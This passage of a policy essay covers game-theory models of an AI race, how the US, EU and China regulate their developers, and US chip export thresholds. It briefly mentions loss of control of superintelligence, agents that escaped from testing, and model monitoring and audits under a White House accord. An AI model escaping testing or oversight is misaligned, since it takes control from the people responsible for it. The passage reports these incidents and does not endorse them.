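Jervis points out that states can also make cooperation more likely by reducing what a state loses when the other cheats. Suppose A has a secure lead, so that holding back alone brings it 40 points instead of 20. At p = 0.10, it then needs only 33% confidence in B. This is the logic behind Amodei's view that chip controls give the United States room to regulate. But Jervis adds that when one state becomes safe by being much stronger, others worry that it can now exploit them. If the controls that protect A also cut B's score for holding back alone from 20 to 0, B needs 71% confidence in A instead of 60%. Export controls can therefore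 make restraint easier for the country that imposes them but harder for its rival, and an agreement requires both countries to hold back.

### Cutting safety to win

In the example, a state either races or does not. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each competitor choose how much risk to run. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

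A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs a higher chance of winning with less safety against the greater risk that its own victory ends in disaster. Winning matters more to a team when enmity is high. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1, where μ measures how much skill matters in the race. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because cutting safety gains a team little when skill decides the race.

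Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
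| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the danger here because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions. A team that knows it is slightly ahead has to cut them too, or its rival can win by taking more risk. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead, enmity is 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can win with a safety level just below 0.4. That gives it a nearly 40% chance of success, while letting the leader win is worth nothing to it. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.1 to remove that temptation, so two well-informed teams that are almost level take almost no precautions.

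This does not make secrecy a good policy. Even in this model, if skill matters little, teams with low enmity can be safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), which presents a later model of races between states, finds that public information is on balance less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. A state that overestimates its rival may also take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Reports like Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese AGI project could have this effect.

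### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making a technology safer can increase the total risk in a race. In the paper's model, states can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its dangers better. If they are holding back because the technology is too risky, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to use it. Economists call this risk compensation.

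In the worked example, two states that trust each other hold back at p = 0.10, and no disaster can occur. If researchers halve p to 0.05, racing becomes the better choice for each state whatever the other does. Both race, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 5%, and each state's average score falls from 70 to 25. If the two had already been racing at p = 0.10, the same research would have cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Safety research helps most clearly when states are already using the dangerous technology. That is closer to the present situation in AI, where developers in both countries are building the most capable models they can.

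Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, tends to wait. But a highly hostile state that is not far behind may deploy early because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that nearly equal teams are the most dangerous when everyone knows the rankings. The findings differ partly because a state that can wait and learn has a reason for caution that a team in a single contest lacks. Neither result supports a simple rule that a wider American lead makes the world safer.

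Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the best model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible, and the further ahead the model gets, the higher the risk can rise.

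If racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the racing speed, keeping pace with safety costs them five percentage points of growth a year. Both are then better off pacing if a race carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. Even so, each might be tempted to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study (a pair of strategies from which neither company gains by departing). At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, only pacing is, and the leader voluntarily pauses once it is far enough above the safety level.

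Two of Fudenberg and Koh's findings seem to contradict the older models. The first is that faster safety research favours pacing, because companies that wait for it give up less. Stafford and colleagues considered a different change, a reduction in the danger of using a given technology today. The second is that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival. Learning who is ahead can therefore provoke a race, even though being able to see whether a rival is still holding back can prevent one.

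### How bad a disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when fear of losing control of a superintelligence would make a state pause out of self-interest. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and that a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. C is the harm from losing control, measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

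When two equally capable states see a rival's victory as worth nothing to them, and ability largely decides who wins, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. These thresholds are lower if the states see a rival's victory as less bad.

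The thresholds are very different for unequal states. If the leader would win 80% of the time at equal levels of safety, it will match a pause once C exceeds 0.04, while the state behind will do so only once C exceeds 3.1. On this account, China would need persuading, not the United States. But under a pause in this model, one state still wins the contest safely, and the leader keeps its 80% chance of being that state. A real moratorium would prevent either state from winning for as long as it lasted, so the model probably understates what the leader would give up.

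*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that making a catastrophe larger need not deter either side from moving first. The catastrophe would hurt both sides, so it cancels out of each side's decision. The same is true in the worked example whenever B races, because A gains 30 points by racing too, whatever the value of p.

The disagreement is over whether one state's restraint makes the world safer while the other keeps racing. If each racing state separately ran the risk p, two would be almost twice as dangerous as one. If p were above roughly 0.064, A would then do better to hold back regardless of what B did, and restraint would not require trust. Separate risks seem plausible for accidents that any hurried laboratory could cause, but less so if the danger lies in one particular invention that somebody will make anyway.

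Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have also built game-theory models in which cooperation depends on the assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn before anyone reaches AGI and their beliefs about its costs and arrival date. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once risks such as misuse and loss of control accumulate on the way to AGI.

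### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman make a stronger claim than any of these models. They argue that the assumptions which motivate a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and put their survival first. On those assumptions, they see three dangers:

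- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid a serious risk of this only if its rivals were unaware of the danger, if it could hide the project, or if they expected to win themselves. Good security against spies makes matters worse, since a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.
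- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also be able to defeat its owner's. And a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country, which could end the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

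They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state races only if it expects the other to. The danger of war supports this conclusion. If racing alone carried even a 10% chance of a war that would subtract 400 points, its value in the worked example would fall from 100 to 60, below the 70 for mutual restraint, even with no risk of an accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, likewise predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

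But a stag hunt can still end in a race, and Katzke and Futerman give widely different figures for how much trust would prevent one. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their explanation requires the values given here.) A state with those payoffs should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 12% likely to do the same.

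Elsewhere they imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control the system. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and regards that outcome as just as disastrous as losing control of its own. A government that puts survival first would then race, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. Their two assumptions do not determine which set of numbers is closer to the truth, so those assumptions alone do not show that the race is self-defeating.

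Concentrated power would harm the citizens of a democracy, but that danger may not deter a state from racing. The people who would control the system might welcome the power, and they may be the ones who decide whether to race.

The argument does not apply to a government that rejects its first assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which weakens the case for racing but also removes part of a rival's reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman note that most American politicians want a general technological lead over China, and they do not claim that this goal is self-defeating. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who expect one sudden, decisive invention, and applies much less to a government that expects years of gradual competition.

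### Firms, elections and different estimates of p

Most of these models treat a country as one player that can decide how fast its developers go, but American developers also race one another. In Armstrong's model, at full enmity, the risk of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five, even when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. A government that wants to hold back must first restrain all its companies, and if one of them moves abroad or hides its work, a foreign rival may read that as cheating by the state.

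Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues point out that the ruling party in the United States has its own election to win every four years and may gain from policies that harm the country later. A president has less reason to give up growth now if a disaster is unlikely until after they leave office. Rival states also have to worry about future governments because, as Jervis observed, even leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors.

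Leaders also disagree about p, as do experts, and every threshold above depends on it. Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control. The researchers were not asked about the added risk from a race, but with opinion so divided, their estimates of it could easily fall on both sides of the 6% at which the worked example changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

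If A's leaders believe that p is 0.02 and B's believe that it is 0.10, A will race whatever B does. B knows this, so it will race too, even though it expects the result to be terrible. Both may race even if they agree about p. Suppose both believe that p is 0.10, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other believes it is 0.02. Each can then be at most 50% confident that the other will hold back, but at p = 0.10 each would need to be more than 60% confident of that to hold back itself, so both race.

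## How states treat their own developers

In most of these models, a government decides how far to hold back by weighing its rival's likely choice against the risk of disaster. It may also be lenient with a developer simply because the company is domestic. A national champion is a company that a government favours because it relies on the company to hold the country's place in an important industry. The government can give it money, public contracts, protection from foreign buyers or lighter rules. China has openly named some of its champions. In 2017 its science ministry picked Baidu to lead national work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech.

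If this motive matters much, we would expect a state to soften its rules once it has a company to protect, and to enforce the same rules more strictly against foreign companies than against its own. A state that is strict with its own leading companies would be evidence against the idea.

### Washington against the states

Most binding rules on American developers come from state governments, and since 2025 federal politicians have tried to get rid of them. The first attempt was a budget bill, passed by the House in May 2025, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

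Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ties American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". It set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy a state law may be deceiving their customers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Under that argument, a developer that complied with Colorado's law could face federal action for doing so.

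Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no more power than the president to override state law. But lawsuits can still lead a state to weaken its own law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker version based on notices to the public.

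Minnesota nevertheless banned "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to the law (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). In September the court refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling leaves the company's free-speech argument largely unresolved. Other states have also kept legislating. Six months after Trump's order, ABC News reported that they were "increasingly" doing what he had warned them against (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

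### California's law and the bills in Congress

California does not fit the champion explanation well, because it regulates frontier AI developers even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety plans that cover catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report such dangers.

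The penalties are small, at up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in 13 minutes, based on Epoch AI's estimate. California did regulate companies it had an interest in protecting, but only after rejecting a stronger bill. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. His veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

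Congress may replace state rules with federal ones. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

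The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 deals mainly with two of these. Trahan has since proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so that stronger state laws would survive. Her side now has more bargaining power because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), though Trump can still veto what they pass.

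Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November, Reason magazine objected that the bill's definitions would outlaw some of today's AI, and reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign outside Congress, Team Human, that is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

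### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred promises to binding limits. In August 2026 it agreed a voluntary framework with the main developers but kept the text private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

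*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that each signatory agreed to. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for help with biological or chemical weapons and for hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor also checks it. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

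The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to the following:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

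The deadline is for hiring the auditor, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had finished checking its models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House describing the standards as "minimum internal standards", which leaves open whether all six companies will have to meet the same ones.

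The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. It creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". A breach could still lead to legal trouble indirectly. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as a form of deception, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force. California's SB 53 also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their published safety plans. If Anthropic wrote the accord's audits into its plan and then skipped them, California could try to fine it. Neither kind of legal action would stop the company from training or releasing a model.

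Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News (2026), *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

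Biden relied on voluntary commitments too, from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024 (White House (2024)). But he also issued an executive order that used emergency powers to make developers report their largest training runs to the government, a requirement that ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both parties have therefore preferred voluntary commitments, although hostility to anything beyond them is more recent.

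### Europe's champions and the AI Act

European governments with national AI champions tried to soften the EU's AI Act while it was still under negotiation. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks.

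By then France had Mistral, founded in April 2023, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that announced a funding round of about $500 million that November. Both companies opposed strict rules on the models themselves. Mistral was well placed to make its case in Paris because Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its advisers and shareholders.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper obtained by Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish a document describing each model's capabilities and limits. They would face no penalties at first, although the EU could add some later if companies broke the code. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the technology.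 Apart from the published documents, their proposal is close to what Trump's accord offers.

They did not get it, as the December compromise gave every developer of a general-purpose model some duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. That threshold is a tenth of California's. By the H100 figures used earlier, 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days.

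When negotiators settled on the threshold for the EU AI Act's strictest duties on general-purpose models, the Commission expected it to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Those duties therefore fell on American companies and not on Mistral. Any threshold meant for the most powerful models of 2023 would have had the same effect, so the outcome does not show that the EU was protecting a European champion. Mistral also stayed below the threshold only until July 2024, when Epoch AI estimates it crossed it with Mistral Large 2.

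Mistral also turned out to be less independent than its defenders had suggested. In February 2024, less than three months after the compromise, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had been told that strict rules would benefit American companies like Microsoft.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in key parts of the Act under the name EU AI Champions Initiative. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, gave them part of what they wanted by postponing the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explained that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and the Omnibus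 did not change the date for enforcing them.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first targets may be two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Both had disclosed incidents in which agents escaped from testing, like OpenAI's in July. Some lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

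The European Commission's investigation of two American companies fits the champion explanation well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that both are leading developers and have admitted serious incidents. A similar incident at Mistral would show whether the Commission treats a European company the same way.

### China's strict rules on content

China regulates its own developers more tightly than the United States does, but to address different dangers. Its Interim Measures of August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

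A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including content that incites people to overthrow the state, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's privacy. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a marker in the file's metadata.

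Unlike an American company, a Chinese company needs something close to official permission to offer a chatbot to the public. But China's measures exempt research and any product not offered to the public in China, and they set no compute threshold. The 2024 standard urges developers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

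More recent measures follow the same pattern, and none limits how capable a model may be. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and computing infrastructure and provides for closer monitoring of risks. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for AI companions, which would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and hand over to a human if someone threatened suicide. The export controls on AI technology that China proposed in October 2026 would restrict what goes abroad.

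China's national champions have not been protected from their own government. Alibaba was on the 2017 list, yet in 2020 regulators stopped its affiliate Ant from selling shares to the public, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. Beijing did this while competing with the United States in technology, but it has also given way when a rule threatened to hold back the whole industry. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no large developer could do. The final text requires them to take effective steps to improve the data's truth and accuracy.

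China shows that a state can compete hard in AI and bind its own companies at the same time, if it fears something they might do. Beijing fears uncontrolled political speech and has written detailed tests for it. China's treatment of domestic and foreign developers can't be compared, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there.

### What explains the light rules

American officials mainly cite fear of China to explain their reluctance to impose binding limits on leading AI developers. Other possible explanations are lobbying by companies, the desire for growth and tax revenue, military demand, and doubt that the risks are real. Most of the evidence fits several of these explanations, so the useful cases are those in which they predict different government actions.

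Fear of a rival cannot explain why the Justice Department took xAI's side against Minnesota's ban on fake nude images. Such a ban does not slow the training of a more powerful model, and the EU has banned apps that make these images since 2 December 2026 without anyone suggesting that China will benefit. A general dislike of state regulation, sympathy for the company or a sincere view about free speech could explain the department's position.

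California regulates AI developers more strictly than Washington does, even though its budget depends on taxes from people who work for these companies and the companies have every reason to lobby in Sacramento. If growth or lobbying decided the matter, California should be the more lenient of the two. One obvious difference is that a state government does not run an army or set policy toward China. Party is another difference, but it does not explain everything. In early 2026, the White House told Utah's Republican leaders that it was categorically opposed to an AI transparency bill proposed by a Republican legislator in the state.

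Commercial competition can be enough to make states resist binding rules, even without a military rival. In 2023, France and Germany resisted such rules because they worried about falling behind companies from the United States, an ally.

Lobbying is harder to judge because the companies want different things. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman among others, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Some AI companies have asked for an exemption from competition law so they could slow down together, but the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both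 safety rules and this exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

His suspicion is reasonable, since complying with rules that a large company can easily afford may ruin a small competitor. But if he is right, lobbying can produce strict rules as well as lax ones. The administration has sided with the companies that want fewer rules, and their money alone does not explain why. Nvidia's success in loosening limits on chip sales to China is better evidence of corporate influence, because a government guided only by fear of China would have refused to loosen them.

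Military demand only partly explains why states resist binding limits on their developers, because a government can bind them and exempt its own armed forces, as the EU did by leaving military uses out of the AI Act. The Pentagon's interest in AI can also lead Washington to treat a developer harshly. The Trump administration warns against burdening leading American developers, but it punished Anthropic in February 2026 for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked these measures in March.

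The administration's doubt about AI risks is at best selective. It restricts chip exports because it believes that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it seems less worried about American companies losing control of their own systems. After the July hacking incidents tested that confidence, officials responded with the accord and, a day later, an FTC inquiry into risks to consumers, the first major federal regulatory action after the incidents (Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The administration still did not ask Congress for a binding safety law. Either the incidents did not convince it that the risk was serious, or they did and it had other reasons to hold back.

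Fear of China probably best explains why Washington resists limits on the most capable models. It does not explain the campaign against state laws on discrimination and fake nudes, which more likely comes from a broader wish to spare the industry or please parts of it. The next Congress will help to distinguish these explanations, because a different party will control both chambers in January, while the rivalry with China and the Pentagon's needs will be the same as in December. If a bill that binds developers then passes, even one that Trump vetoes, party politics and donors mattered more than the rivalry. If Democrats have the votes to pass one but also hold back and cite China, the fear of losing the lead is stronger than its critics think.

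## How US chip rules decide what needs a licence

Companies that sell chips to AI developers already work under binding rules, while Congress is still arguing over whether to bind the developers themselves. BIS wrote the first rules on AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since, often because buyers or sellers had found a legal way around them. Whether a sale needs a licence now depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will use it for.

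The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually issues these rules as interim final rules, which can take effect before the public comments on them. After the 2022 rule, one commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it. Another counted tens of millions of items, including components and programs, that someone would have to check. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rejects the complaint about complexity, although the bureau did simplify some calculations. It adds that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Opponents of AI safety rules often object to burdens of this kind, but two administrations have accepted them for chip sellers.

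### How powerful the chip is

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two thresholds, one for how fast it does arithmetic and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. BIS set the second threshold at 600 gigabytes per second. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

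The bureau now calls the arithmetic measure total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number a chip works with. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second if its numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score either way. The threshold was 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the examples of a chip that reaches it with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Sellers must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, but leave out any gain from skipping zeros.

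The data sheet for Nvidia's H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, and half that, 1,979 trillion, for ordinary ones. The rules count the second figure, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, so it also exceeded the limit on link speed.

Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. It had essentially the same arithmetic power for AI work, but its link speed was cut to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both arithmetic power and link speed, so the H800 didn't need one. Slower links waste some computing time, but engineers can recover much of it by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

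In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed and introduced performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres

Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap, older silicon. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that have the same total computing power.

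If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal parts and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. But each chip's area would also be a quarter as large, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the new limits. Cutting the design into ten parts would avoid the limits, because the rule doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. The buyer would then have to package, power and connect ten times as many chips.

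The 2023 rule sorts data-centre chips into two groups. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS meant one for the most powerful chips and the other for weaker ones that could still train large AI systems. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily gives the limits for the weaker group.

- The most powerful group covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
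- The weaker group covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The table applies both rules to five chips, using figures from Nvidia's specifications. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Its density figure is approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
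|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | about 22 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia built the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. The chip uses the same large die as the H100 but has only 15% of its arithmetic performance. A density limit encourages this compromise because a designer can stay below it only by using a lot of silicon for little computing power.

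TPP does not measure memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model more than arithmetic does, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory as the model writes an answer. The H20's memory is faster than the original H100's, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. The H20 can therefore match or beat the H100 at some of the work of running a finished model, though it is far worse for training one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. BIS had removed link speed from the general rule 18 months earlier.

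A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but only a fifteenth of the B200's. Unless BIS raises the limits or approves exceptions, the best chip China can buy without a licence falls further behind each new generation.

Ordinary gaming chips can also do AI work, but BIS has tried not to restrict them. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), the 2023 rule exempts most consumer chips, and sellers of a small number of high-end ones only have to notify the bureau before exporting them.

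### Where the chip goes

The 2022 controls on AI chips applied to China. A year later BIS extended them to Macau and every country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Officials deny licences for these destinations by default. The 2023 rule also requires licences for countries on two other lists, which BIS keeps for reasons of national security and missile proliferation. These countries include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Officials approve licences for them by default, unless the buyer belongs to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's main worry was that chips sold there would end up in China. Close allies are exempt even if they appear on one of the lists.

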